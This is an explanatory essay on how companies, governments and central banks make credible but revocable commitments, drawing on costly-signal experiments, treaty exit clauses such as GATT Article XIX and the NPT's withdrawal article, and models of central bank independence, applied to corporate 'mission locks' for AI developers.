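| Paid later | Installment costs: a company signs a ten-year contract for outside audits | Tied hands: a company will owe a penalty if it drops its mission |

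Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future. If the United States builds a nuclear base to reassure an ally, construction is a sunk cost, but running the base is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a NATO base. The ally has to judge whether the payments will continue. If the sender can stop them, the signal may need a hand-tying arrangement to back it up.

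Reducible costs are ones the sender has already incurred but can offset by following through. Quek gives the everyday example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing takes effort but makes leaving easier. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo, which would have made a war less costly for the United States without making victory more likely.

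To test all four, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults in December 2017 and assigned each of them to one kind of signal. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the signal cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
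|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when the cost was reducible. For the other three types, ratings were slightly lower with a low cost than with none, though the difference was not statistically significant. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can suggest a lack of resolve. Installment costs were the weakest of the four, since even a high cost was not significantly more convincing than none.

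Comparing ratings down a column is not a sound way to rank the signals. A cost of zero is the same in every row, yet its ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios must have mattered. People also don't always respond to signals as the theory predicts. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents gave way just as often when players had not sunk costs. Still, if people judge companies as they judged Country X, a token mission clause may earn a company no more trust than a press release.

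### Sorting the parts of a mission lock

Legal fees are the most obvious sunk cost among the usual features of a mission lock, but they are usually the weakest evidence of good faith because they are small relative to the company's value. Donated equity is much stronger evidence, because founders who irrevocably give away a third of their shares have lost that money whatever happens to the mission.

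A lower valuation is harder to classify. Suppose a start-up needs $20 million. If investors value the company at $100 million including the new money, they get 20% of it. If the mission lock makes them value it at $80 million, they get 25%. The founders have given up an extra 5% of their company, which is a sunk cost.

But if dropping the lock would raise the price of the shares the founders still own, the discount also rewards them for dropping it. A recoverable discount works like the inverse form of reducible cost that Quek briefly mentions, which makes following through more costly and so makes the sender less credible. The discount is evidence that the founders were willing to make a sacrifice, but it gives them more reason to stop making it as the company grows.

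Voting rules, outside vetoes and public reputation make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment. Winning over extra stockholders or the holder of a veto may take months and require concessions, and people disappointed by the reversal may punish the company afterwards.

Penalties for dropping a mission separate sincere companies from opportunists better than a legal fee does. Both kinds of company pay the same fee, but only the opportunist expects to face the penalty. This works only if the penalty is larger than what the opportunist hopes to gain by dropping the mission, and outsiders can see that it is.

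### How far should adoption change anyone's mind?

How much a commitment reveals about a company depends on what opportunists do. In an invented group of 100 companies, 50 are sincere and 50 are opportunists. An outsider who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it is sincere at 50%.

Suppose that half of 100 companies are sincere and half are opportunists. If 90% of the sincere companies adopt a mission lock, and 60% of the opportunists do too because it is cheap and easy to undo, then 45 sincere companies and 30 opportunists have one. Adoption therefore raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to 60%.

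Now suppose that adoption is expensive enough that only 10% of the opportunists go ahead. There are still 45 sincere adopters but only 5 opportunists, so the estimate rises to 90%. The sincere companies have behaved no differently, but outsiders can trust them more because fewer opportunists are imitating them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this in one line:

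odds after = odds before × (share of sincere companies that do it ÷ share of opportunists that do it)

The odds that the company is acting in good faith start at 1 to 1. With the cheap lock, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. With the expensive lock, the ratio is 9, which raises the probability to 90%. The size of the sacrifice matters only if it changes the ratio, so a large sacrifice that opportunists would be just as likely to make leaves the estimate unchanged.

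### Staying is informative only if leaving was possible

Suppose each of the 75 companies with the cheap lock could make a great deal of money by dropping it, and that 90% of the sincere companies and 30% of the opportunists keep it. That leaves, on average, 40.5 sincere companies and 9 opportunists with the lock, so a company that kept it is about 82% likely to be sincere, compared with about 18% for one that dropped it.

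If the companies had been unable to revoke their locks, all 75 would have kept them, including the 30 that were not sincere. The estimated chance that a company was sincere would have stayed at 60% (45 of 75), because keeping a lock is not evidence of a company's character when it has no choice.

Revocability thus makes adopting a commitment weaker evidence of good faith, since opportunists can sign up while planning to leave, and makes keeping it later stronger evidence. But in the example, about 25 of the 75 companies abandon their missions, and the people those missions protected may care more about that than about knowing which companies were sincere.

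A penalty for leaving has a mixed effect for the same reason. It makes companies more likely to keep the lock, but the stronger it is, the less credit their directors can claim for keeping it. Suppose the same 75 companies face a heavy penalty introduced after they adopted the lock, so that 95% of the sincere ones and 80% of the opportunists now keep it. Many more missions survive, but a company that keeps its lock is only about 64% likely to be sincere, because the penalty also deters most opportunists from leaving.

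Keeping a revocable commitment to a mission is evidence of good faith only if the company had something to gain by dropping it. Otherwise an opportunist would have kept it too, and keeping it for ten years is no stronger evidence than keeping it for one. The people who were tempted must also be the ones with the power to drop the mission. If a trustee with no shares blocks a lucrative sale that the directors wanted, the mission survives, but its survival is evidence about the trustee rather than the directors.

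Outsiders also have to know that the company was tempted. Suppose they can see that a company still has its lock but think there is only a 50% chance that anyone offered it a good reason to give the lock up. Every company keeps the lock if there is no offer. Averaged over both cases, a sincere company has a 95% chance of keeping it and an opportunist has a 65% chance, so seeing the lock still in place raises the estimated probability that the company is sincere from 60% to only about 69%. A board that turns down a huge offer in private may deserve a good deal of trust, but the public has no way of knowing that.

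If the same percentages applied to a second temptation, a company that kept its lock both times would be about 93% likely to be sincere. But they may not apply, because an opportunist that resisted once may be waiting for a better offer. Passing up $10 million to protect its reputation is sensible for a company that expects that reputation to be worth $1 billion later, so a record of resisting small temptations is weak evidence that a company would resist a large one.

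## Can an exit clause make a commitment stronger?

Someone who makes a binding commitment may later come under so much pressure that they abandon it entirely. Governments run this risk whenever they sign a treaty, so most treaties give them some way out. If leaving carries a penalty, but not too heavy a one, a treaty with an exit can outlast one without, and governments may be willing to promise more in it. A company could build the same kind of exit into its mission, though it is harder to see who would penalize the company for using it.

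### Escape, renegotiation and withdrawal

An escape clause lets a government suspend an obligation for a while without leaving the treaty. An expiry date or renegotiation clause reopens the bargain for everyone at a set time. A withdrawal clause lets one government leave for good, usually after giving notice. The corporate equivalents would be suspending a mission clause for a year, putting it to a renewal vote every ten years, and amending the charter to delete it.

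Trade law has a particularly detailed escape clause. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement under which countries cut their tariffs, lets a government restore a trade barrier if a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in effect since 1995, sets the terms. The government must first hold a public investigation, hear from importers and exporters, and publish its reasons. The barrier may last up to four years, or up to eight with an extension, and the government must lower it in stages if it lasts more than one year. After removing it, the government generally has to wait as long as the barrier lasted, or two years if that is longer, before imposing another such barrier on the same product.

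The government should also offer the exporting countries trade concessions worth about as much as they have lost. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw concessions of similar value, but they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the government followed the rules.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states withdraw but not temporarily suspend their obligations. Under Article X, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 used almost the same words. Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that such clauses let the departing state judge for itself whether the grounds exist.

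A notice period can mean little when nobody has the authority to interpret it. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of the required three months.

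Article X also gave the treaty an initial duration of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, describes long, hard bargaining over the initial duration, in which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually made concessions to the states without nuclear weapons.

Exit terms vary widely. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which members may leave at any time, with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. A delay that outlasts one change of government may not restrain a later government, as the Paris Agreement on climate change shows. The agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United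 States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and his successor rejoined within months. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired and he had to wait only a year.

### A model of costly escape

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, worked out when governments would want an escape clause and how large the penalty for using it should be. In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In any one period, each does best if it raises its barriers while the other keeps to the agreement, but both do worse if both raise them than if neither does.

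Domestic firms press each government for protection, and neither government can predict how hard they will press. New technology may threaten an industry's jobs, or a close election may make its workers' votes decisive. The more pressure a government faces, the more it would gain by breaking the agreement in the current period. Call this gain *B*.

Without an escape clause, each government threatens to end cooperation forever if the other cheats. The threat is certain to hold only if even the largest possible temptation is worth less than future cooperation:

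largest *B* < (*P* − *N*) × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

*P* is a government's average payoff per period when both cooperate, *N* is its average payoff when neither does, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the government values the next period compared with this one. If the condition fails, a single bad year can end an agreement that both governments would have liked to keep.

Now let a government break the agreement for one period if it publicly pays a penalty, *k*. Let *K* be the penalty at which it would be indifferent between paying up and leaving for good. Its choice then depends on the size of the temptation:

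- If *B* is less than *k*, breaking the agreement isn't worth the penalty, so it complies.
- If *B* is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it raises its barriers, pays the penalty and goes back to complying in the next period.
- If *B* and *k* are both greater than *K*, it leaves.

When one government uses the escape clause, the other doesn't retaliate, because it may need the clause itself one day. A government pays the penalty without anyone having to collect it, because its partner would otherwise treat the escape as cheating and end cooperation. The international institution only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other governments.

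The two governments first bargain over the penalty, *k*. If it is too low, they will use the clause constantly and the agreement will restrain them very little. If it is above *K*, neither will use the clause, and the agreement will break down the first time the pressure becomes severe enough. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments will settle on a moderate penalty, never one above *K*.

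They also argue that an escape clause makes agreements easier to reach. In work separate from his study of signals, Fearon had found that states bargain harder over a deal's terms the longer they expect it to last. States have less reason to hold out if they can escape an obligation that turns out badly.

### What the penalty does

An invented example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Each year, a government's gain from breaking a trade agreement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its partners lose 60 each time it breaks the agreement. The last column gives the government's gain minus its partners' loss, averaged over all years, assuming the government never leaves the agreement. The penalty doesn't directly affect this figure because the government pays it to its partners.

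| Penalty | Years in which the government uses the clause | Average net gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −4.5 |
| 60 | 40% | +8 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the government uses the exit clause whenever it would gain more than 10, which happens in nine years out of ten. In more than half of those years, it gains less than the 60 its partners lose, and it pays them only 10 in compensation.

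If the penalty is 60, the same as the partners' loss, the company exits only when it gains more than they lose. Its gain in those years averages 80, so after fully compensating the partners it is still 20 better off on average. Contract lawyers call this efficient breach.

With a penalty of 100, the government never uses the clause, which is excellent for its partners as long as it stays in the agreement. But if staying is worth only 80 to the government, it will leave in the first year that the temptation exceeds 80. There is a one in five chance of that each year. On average, its partners get four years of perfect compliance and then nothing, and the agreement has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. With a penalty of 60, the government never has a reason to leave, because using the clause and accepting the penalty is better than losing something worth 80.

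An exit clause makes a commitment last longer only if the commitment might otherwise have broken. If staying were worth 150 to the government, no temptation would be large enough to make it leave, and with an exit added at 60 it would comply in six years out of ten instead of every year. People who want to weaken a commitment therefore have a motive to exaggerate the risk that it will collapse.

### How often treaties have exits, and how often states use them

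In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports on a random sample of 234 treaties covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 70% have withdrawal clauses and 19% have escape clauses. Only 13 treaties have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. More than 80% of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

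Koremenos argues that escape and withdrawal clauses don't simply soften treaties, because details such as whether a state needs approval to escape or how much notice it must give make them hard to abuse. The figures suggest that governments think carefully about exits, but they can't show that treaties with exits last longer, because too few treaties lack one to allow a useful comparison.

Helfer found that between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost even one member through withdrawal. Easy exits have evidently not led to mass withdrawal. But many treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway, and a state that finds an obligation inconvenient can often quietly ignore it instead of leaving.

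Helfer's argument centers on the difference between withdrawing from a treaty, which is public and lawful, and breaching it, which is unlawful and often secret. A state that announces it is leaving exposes its decision to scrutiny and shows some respect for the rules. Similarly, a company's board makes its decision public when it formally suspends its mission clause, whereas it can abandon the clause without telling anyone by reinterpreting it until it permits anything.

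States also use exits as a bargaining tool. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. It also gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention on air travel, then cancelled the notice after getting the new liability rules it wanted. A company's directors could similarly threaten to use an exit to win concessions from whoever guards the mission.

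The history of Article XIX gives some support to the claim that governments use an exit less when they must give something up to use it. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the article only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but have used antidumping rules more than two thousand times since 1970. Those rules let a government tax imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, without compensating the exporting country. Governments also avoided Article XIX by persuading other countries to limit their exports "voluntarily". The WTO lists cars, steel and semiconductors among the products covered by these arrangements.

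The 1995 safeguards rules delayed retaliation for three years, which made the official exit easier to use, and banned voluntary export limits, which had been one of the alternatives to it. A company faces the same problem if it makes its mission clause hard to repeal but leaves its directors free to move the valuable business into a subsidiary that the clause does not cover.

Arms control fits the model less well. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no temporary escapes, and suggest that governments face fewer domestic surprises over weapons than over trade. A simpler explanation is that no government would tolerate its rival building forbidden missiles for a year, whatever the penalty. The United States withdrew from the first treaty in 2002 and the second in 2019, as the model would predict for rigid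 agreements. Nobody can know whether an escape clause would have saved them.

### When an exit creates the pressure to use it

Flexible treaties have drawbacks even if nobody leaves. Helfer observes that states will invest less in complying if they fear their partners may soon withdraw. Strict exit terms also discourage states that are not serious from joining. The same sorting makes a mission lock more informative when adopting it requires a greater sacrifice.

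A more serious objection is that an exit can create the pressure it was meant to relieve. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, political pressure arises at random, regardless of the agreement's rules. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* instead lets that pressure depend on the agreement's design. An industry has more reason to pay for lobbyists if the government has a lawful way to give it what it wants.

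Obstfeld (1996) studied the problem in currency markets in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. A government with a fixed exchange rate promises to hold its currency at a set value, but it may have the right to devalue in hard times if it accepts some political damage. Well-designed clauses of this kind can in principle make a country better off. But such clauses can also leave it far worse off than an irrevocably fixed rate would, and the shift from a good outcome to a bad one can look like a sudden speculative attack.

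The trouble is that fear of a devaluation can cause one. If the pressure to devalue is 50 and the political damage from devaluing would be 60, the government will hold the rate. But traders who start to fear a devaluation will demand higher interest rates for holding the currency, and those rates hurt the economy. If that adds 20 to the pressure, the government will devalue. If traders had known that the government could not devalue, they would have had no reason to fear it.

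In 1992 Britain and Italy left Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands but let members renegotiate them. Rosendorff and Milner blame the mechanism for becoming too rigid, while Obstfeld's argument suggests that the possibility of devaluing was a source of instability. Both could be right, since an exit can be too difficult to use in an orderly way and still plausible enough for traders to bet on. Declaring a rate irrevocable would avoid the problem only if the government truly couldn't abandon it, and a government that can break its own laws has an exit even without a written clause. Economists make similar arguments in their models of inflation.

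Companies are open to the same kind of attack. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $80 if it kept its mission and $100 if it dropped it. Investors who think it will probably drop the mission might pay $95, and will then lose $15 a share if the board keeps it. Because they expected the board to drop the mission, they now have a reason to press it to do so. If they had been sure the mission would stay, they would have paid $80 and lost nothing.

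### Putting a price on a company's exit

Five features of treaties can make exit harder without preventing it. The last column of the table gives an invented example of how a mission lock might include each one.

| Feature | Trade safeguards | Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A possible mission lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Imports seriously injure an industry, or threaten to | Extraordinary events jeopardise supreme interests | A new law makes the mission illegal to pursue |
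| An outside judge | WTO dispute panels, if another member complains | None | A court, or a body whose members the company cannot remove |
| Notice | Immediate notification, and talks with exporters | Three months | One year, in public |
| A price paid to those harmed | Equivalent trade concessions | None | Money for a fund that serves the people the mission protects |
| Automatic return | The barrier ends within eight years | None | The suspension lapses after a year |

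The grounds for exit need the most care, since vague grounds barely limit the company. A clause that applies whenever the board thinks the company's "vital interests" are at stake gives the board the same freedom as Article X gives a government. Grounds are also dangerous if the people who would profit from an exit can bring them about. If a company may suspend its mission when it cannot raise money, investors can trigger the exit by refusing to invest. Some AI developers' safety policies make an exception for competitors' actions, which at least puts the trigger outside the company, though still within the industry.

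An outside judge makes the other features enforceable, as North Korea's arithmetic showed. The judge also needs the power to stop an exit that does not meet the clause's terms. WTO panels normally rule after a government has put up a trade barrier, which is tolerable for a tariff because the government can remove it. A company cannot undo selling its laboratory or publishing a dangerous design, so a judge would have to rule before the exit took effect.

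Notice gives employees time to leave, donors time to object and legislators time to act. It is valuable even if the company is certain to go ahead, unlike a penalty whose only purpose is to deter.

The exit charge has to grow with the company. A charge of $60 million might be prohibitive for a start-up and trivial for the same company ten years later, so it would be better to set it as a share of the company's value, or of what the stockholders stand to gain. The charge should also go to the people harmed, because if the company pays its own stockholders, it is hardly penalised and the victims get nothing.

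Reinstating a suspended commitment automatically separates a real emergency from a change of heart. If a suspension lapses after a year, the directors have to prove their case again to extend it, whereas a deleted clause stays deleted unless somebody campaigns to restore it. But reinstatement is harder for a company than for a government, because investors who buy shares during the suspension will expect the profits that came with it and may demand compensation when the mission resumes.

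### The public cannot retaliate

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments accept the penalty voluntarily because their partners could otherwise end cooperation. An exporting country that loses sales of steel can raise its own tariffs on wheat. If a company abandons its mission, the public has no similar concession to withdraw. Customers and employees can leave, but they may not be the people the mission protected. A legislature can impose new rules, but only slowly, and the company can lobby against them.

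Evidence about who punishes treaty withdrawal supports the same conclusion. Averell Schmidt argues that a state which withdraws damages its relations with the treaty's other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. In Schmidt's view, this explains why states react differently to the same withdrawal. If companies are similar, the people who dealt directly with a company will impose most of the penalty when it abandons a commitment.

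Treaty partners also tolerate escapes because they may want to use the clause themselves. The public will never need to escape from a company's mission, so it gets nothing in return for tolerating the company's escape. A single permanent exit also ends a mission lock, because the lock binds only one company. By contrast, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organisation can generally survive the loss of one member, though losing several can be fatal.

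The penalty for using the clause is also set differently. Two governments that might each need the clause have reason to choose a fair penalty because neither knows which of them will face it, whereas founders know that only their own company will. Rosendorff and Milner expect a government to prefer a lower penalty if special interests can easily capture it. By the same logic, the founders most likely to want the exit will try to keep the penalty low, so outsiders can learn something from the penalty that founders choose.

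A company could partly make up for the public's limited leverage by handing over the penalty in advance. It might give an independent foundation shares to hold as security, with instructions to sell them for the benefit of those harmed if the company drops its mission. The foundation would have something to withhold, as a trading partner does, as long as the company could not replace the foundation's trustees or change their instructions.

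## Why do people trust central banks whose independence can be repealed?

Many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates, and most of them could take that power back by passing a law. People still sign ten-year loans and three-year wage deals assuming that the bank will keep inflation low. If that trust is justified, a revocable commitment can be very valuable, and a company might be able to copy whatever makes it work.

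### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can end up breaking its promises even if it wants only what the public wants, understands the economy and looks far ahead. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, and says it will not build flood defences there. Once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best policy. Builders foresee this and build the houses, so the government ends up paying for defences on a plain it wanted left empty, even though it never made a mistake.

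Inflation can work the same way. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) calculated that an unexpected 1% of inflation in 1981 would have saved the US government about $10 billion. So a government that has promised stable prices has a reason to break its promise once people have acted on it.

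Barro and Gordon put this in a formula for the government's loss in a given year:

loss = ½*a*π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises, and *a* measures how much the government minds that harm. The second term is the benefit of surprising people with inflation, and *b* measures its size.

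Once people have formed their expectations, the government treats πᵉ as fixed. A little more inflation adds *a*π to the harm and *b* to the benefit, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, it chooses 5% inflation. But people can work this out, so they expect 5% and nobody is surprised. The country ends up with 5% inflation and no more output than it would have had with stable prices.

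| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a promise that people believe | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| It breaks a promise that people believe | 0% | 5% | −12.5 (a gain) |
| Nobody believes its promise | 5% | 5% | 12.5 |

The government would most like to be in the second row, but it can't stay there because people stop believing it. It needs a way to reach the first row.

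Without a law, a good reputation might not be enough to make people believe a promise of zero inflation. Barro and Gordon suppose that after surprise inflation, people expect 5% inflation for one year and then trust the government again. A government that broke its promise would gain 12.5 this year and lose 12.5 next year. Any government that cares even slightly less about next year than this year will break the promise, so nobody will believe it.

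People can believe a promise of slightly higher inflation, because the government gains less by breaking it. The lowest inflation a government can credibly promise is about 0.3% if it values next year 90% as much as this year, and about 1.7% if it values next year only half as much. Reputation therefore restrains a desperate government less than a patient one, and presumably the same is true of a company running out of money.

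### Appointing someone stricter

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's *a* is 2 instead of 1, inflation falls from 5% to 2.5% and the public's loss falls from 12.5 to about 3.1. A banker who cared only about inflation would cut it to zero, but would also refuse to help the economy in a recession. Rogoff's ideal banker is therefore stricter than the public but still cares about recessions.

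Susanne Lohmann's 1992 version lets the government override the banker if it is willing to accept political damage. Suppose overriding would do the government 10 units of damage. In a mild recession, the banker's strictness does the government only 4 units of harm, so it does nothing. In a severe recession, full strictness would do 25 units of harm, and the government would step in. The banker expects this and relaxes policy just enough to reduce the harm to 10.

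The power to override thus changes what the banker does in a crisis, although nobody ever uses it. It resembles a treaty's escape clause, except that it works through the threat of being used. An unused override is therefore poor evidence of independence, because the government may have been restrained or the bankers may have been careful never to provoke it. The same is true of a company whose stockholders have never overruled its trustees.

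A third design, which Carl Walsh published in 1995, fines the central banker for inflation. In the example above, a fine of 5 for each percentage point would exactly cancel the benefit of surprising people, so the banker would choose zero inflation.

### Has the problem only moved?

Walsh's fine works only if the government will collect it. Once people have signed contracts expecting zero inflation, the government would gain 12.5 by waiving the fine and letting the banker inflate. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if a government can't commit itself to low inflation, it can't commit itself to a contract with a central bank either, and that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. Rogoff and Maurice Obstfeld added that the government could secretly compensate the banker for the fine.

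McCallum also doubted that the problem was as bad as economists thought. A central bank can respond to recessions without creating too much money on average, so nothing forces it to produce the 5% inflation in the model. On this view, a bank that understands why surprise inflation doesn't help can stop attempting it. That may be true of a sensible central banker, but outsiders still have to judge whether theirs is sensible.

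Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put McCallum's objection into a model. The government announces the banker's terms, people form their expectations, and the government may then change the terms at a cost. If the game is played once, a higher cost of changing the terms brings inflation down but never to zero, unless the cost is infinite. With one convenient set of values, inflation is:

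inflation = 5 ÷ (1 + 4*c*)

where *c* is the weight the government gives to the cost of changing the terms. If *c* is 0, changing them is free and inflation is 5%, as though the government had never delegated. If *c* is 1, inflation is 1%.

More surprisingly, Jensen finds that when the game is repeated, a costly change can make a promise of zero inflation harder to believe. With the same values, a government that runs monetary policy itself can sustain zero inflation through reputation alone if it values next year at least 50% as much as this year. If it delegates and *c* is 1, it has to value next year at least 83% as much, because it has less to lose if it is caught cheating. After it cheated, people would expect 5% inflation without delegation but only 1% with it, because they know that changing the terms is costly. Delegation also reduces the gain from cheating, but by less.

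If companies are like central banks in this respect, a mission clause that is moderately hard to repeal could weaken a company's incentive to keep its word to protect its reputation. Outsiders would still half-trust the company after it broke its word, because the clause would still be there. A company too short-sighted to protect its reputation has no such incentive to weaken, so for that company even a weak clause is an improvement.

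Economists have answered McCallum and Jensen in several ways. Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, assumes that the central banker also has a reputation to protect. If people expect the banker to hit an announced target whatever the government does, the government gains less by interfering, and a fairly high cost of changing the terms may be enough to deter it.

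Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions in Western democracies can make it slow, difficult or impossible to renegotiate a central bank's independence. They consider the European Central Bank a credible example. Its independence rests on a treaty that its members can amend only unanimously, so a single government can't revoke it to help win an election.

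Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, concedes that McCallum is right if the best policy is known in advance, because a government could then write the policy into law as easily as the delegation. But if circumstances may change, a fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, while an official can adapt. That makes delegation more valuable, so the government has reason to do more to make it hard to undo. This is a good argument for giving a company's mission to an independent body instead of spelling it out, since nobody knows what a responsible AI developer will need to do in ten years.

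The best answer, which Rotondi attributes to Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, is that delegation needs to be hard to undo only for as long as existing contracts last. If wage deals run for two years and repeal would take three, workers can bargain for higher wages before the repeal takes effect, so the government can't gain from surprise inflation. A central bank's independence can therefore be effective even if it is quite easy to repeal in the long run. A company's mission has no such time limit, because the people it protects can't renegotiate their exposure to a dangerous product every two years.

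### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison of central bank independence and economic performance. Among 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, those whose laws gave the central bank more independence had lower inflation. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and between 7% and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Countries with independent banks didn't have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

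Central bank independence appears to lower inflation without any downside, but countries whose people hate inflation may be more likely both to create independent central banks and to keep inflation low. Debelle and Fischer raised that possibility in 1994. They also pointed out that Germany's Bundesbank, supposedly the most credible central bank, had presided over two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation down. If people had believed the bank's promises, they should have accepted smaller wage rises straight away, and inflation should have fallen without such deep recessions.

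Adam Posen developed the political explanation in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995). He found no sign that independence made promises to reduce inflation more believable, and argued that an independent central bank also needs a coalition in society willing to defend it. In his account, the most important members are banks and other lenders, because inflation reduces the real value of what borrowers owe them, and a law making the central bank independent is largely a result of their influence. Rotondi notes that Alesina disputed Posen's evidence. The two explanations are hard to separate using averages for a few rich countries.

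Britain provides a sharper test because one decision surprised markets. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds roughly measures the inflation investors expect. At a ten-year horizon, the gap was about 4% before the announcement, fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks, and was below 3% by the end of 1998.

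Britain had had an inflation target since 1992, with politicians setting interest rates, so the target alone had evidently not convinced investors. For the first year of the Bank's independence, investors had only the chancellor's word, because the Bank of England Act did not take effect until June 1998. They seem to have trusted a commitment that the government could have dropped overnight, although doing so would have been humiliating.

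The later part of the fall is weaker evidence than the drop in the first few weeks, because bond yields were falling in many countries and other central banks were also becoming independent. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, calls the British Act the practical end of an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" in economic policymaking.

The Act also contains a power close to Lohmann's override. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury may give the Bank orders on interest rates, but it must put them before Parliament, and they expire within three months. No government used this power in the Act's first 25 years.

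### The pressure on the Federal Reserve

*In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) calls the economic case for independence "as solid as its political foundation is fragile", because central bankers hold power without being elected. Events in the United States have since tested that foundation.

Members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause". A president who could dismiss them at will could undermine the bank's independence without repealing it. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was firing Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. SCMP's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) notes that no president had removed a Fed official since the bank's creation in 1913.

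On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed Cook to stay in her job while she fights her dismissal, by a vote of 5–4 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026). ABC News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026) reports that the Court found Trump had not given Cook the protections she was entitled to. That finding seems to leave open whether a president who followed the proper procedure could remove a governor for similar reasons.

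On the same day, the Court also ruled on Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. He had given no cause, although the law required one. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the six conservative justices upheld the firing and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous decision that had protected the heads of independent agencies for 91 years. They made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

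Congress had not repealed the law that required cause to remove Slaughter, but the Court held that the requirement was unconstitutional. Anyone who relies on a legal lock, including a company, also relies on judges to keep enforcing it. If one vote in Cook's case had gone the other way, the Fed's governors would have lost their protection too, at least temporarily.

Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, replaced Jerome Powell as Federal Reserve chair without a court case when Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026. A chair serves for four years, so most presidents get to appoint one, and a president who waits for the term to end can change the bank's leadership without breaking any rule. However, the chair has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, which limits what a single appointment can achieve.

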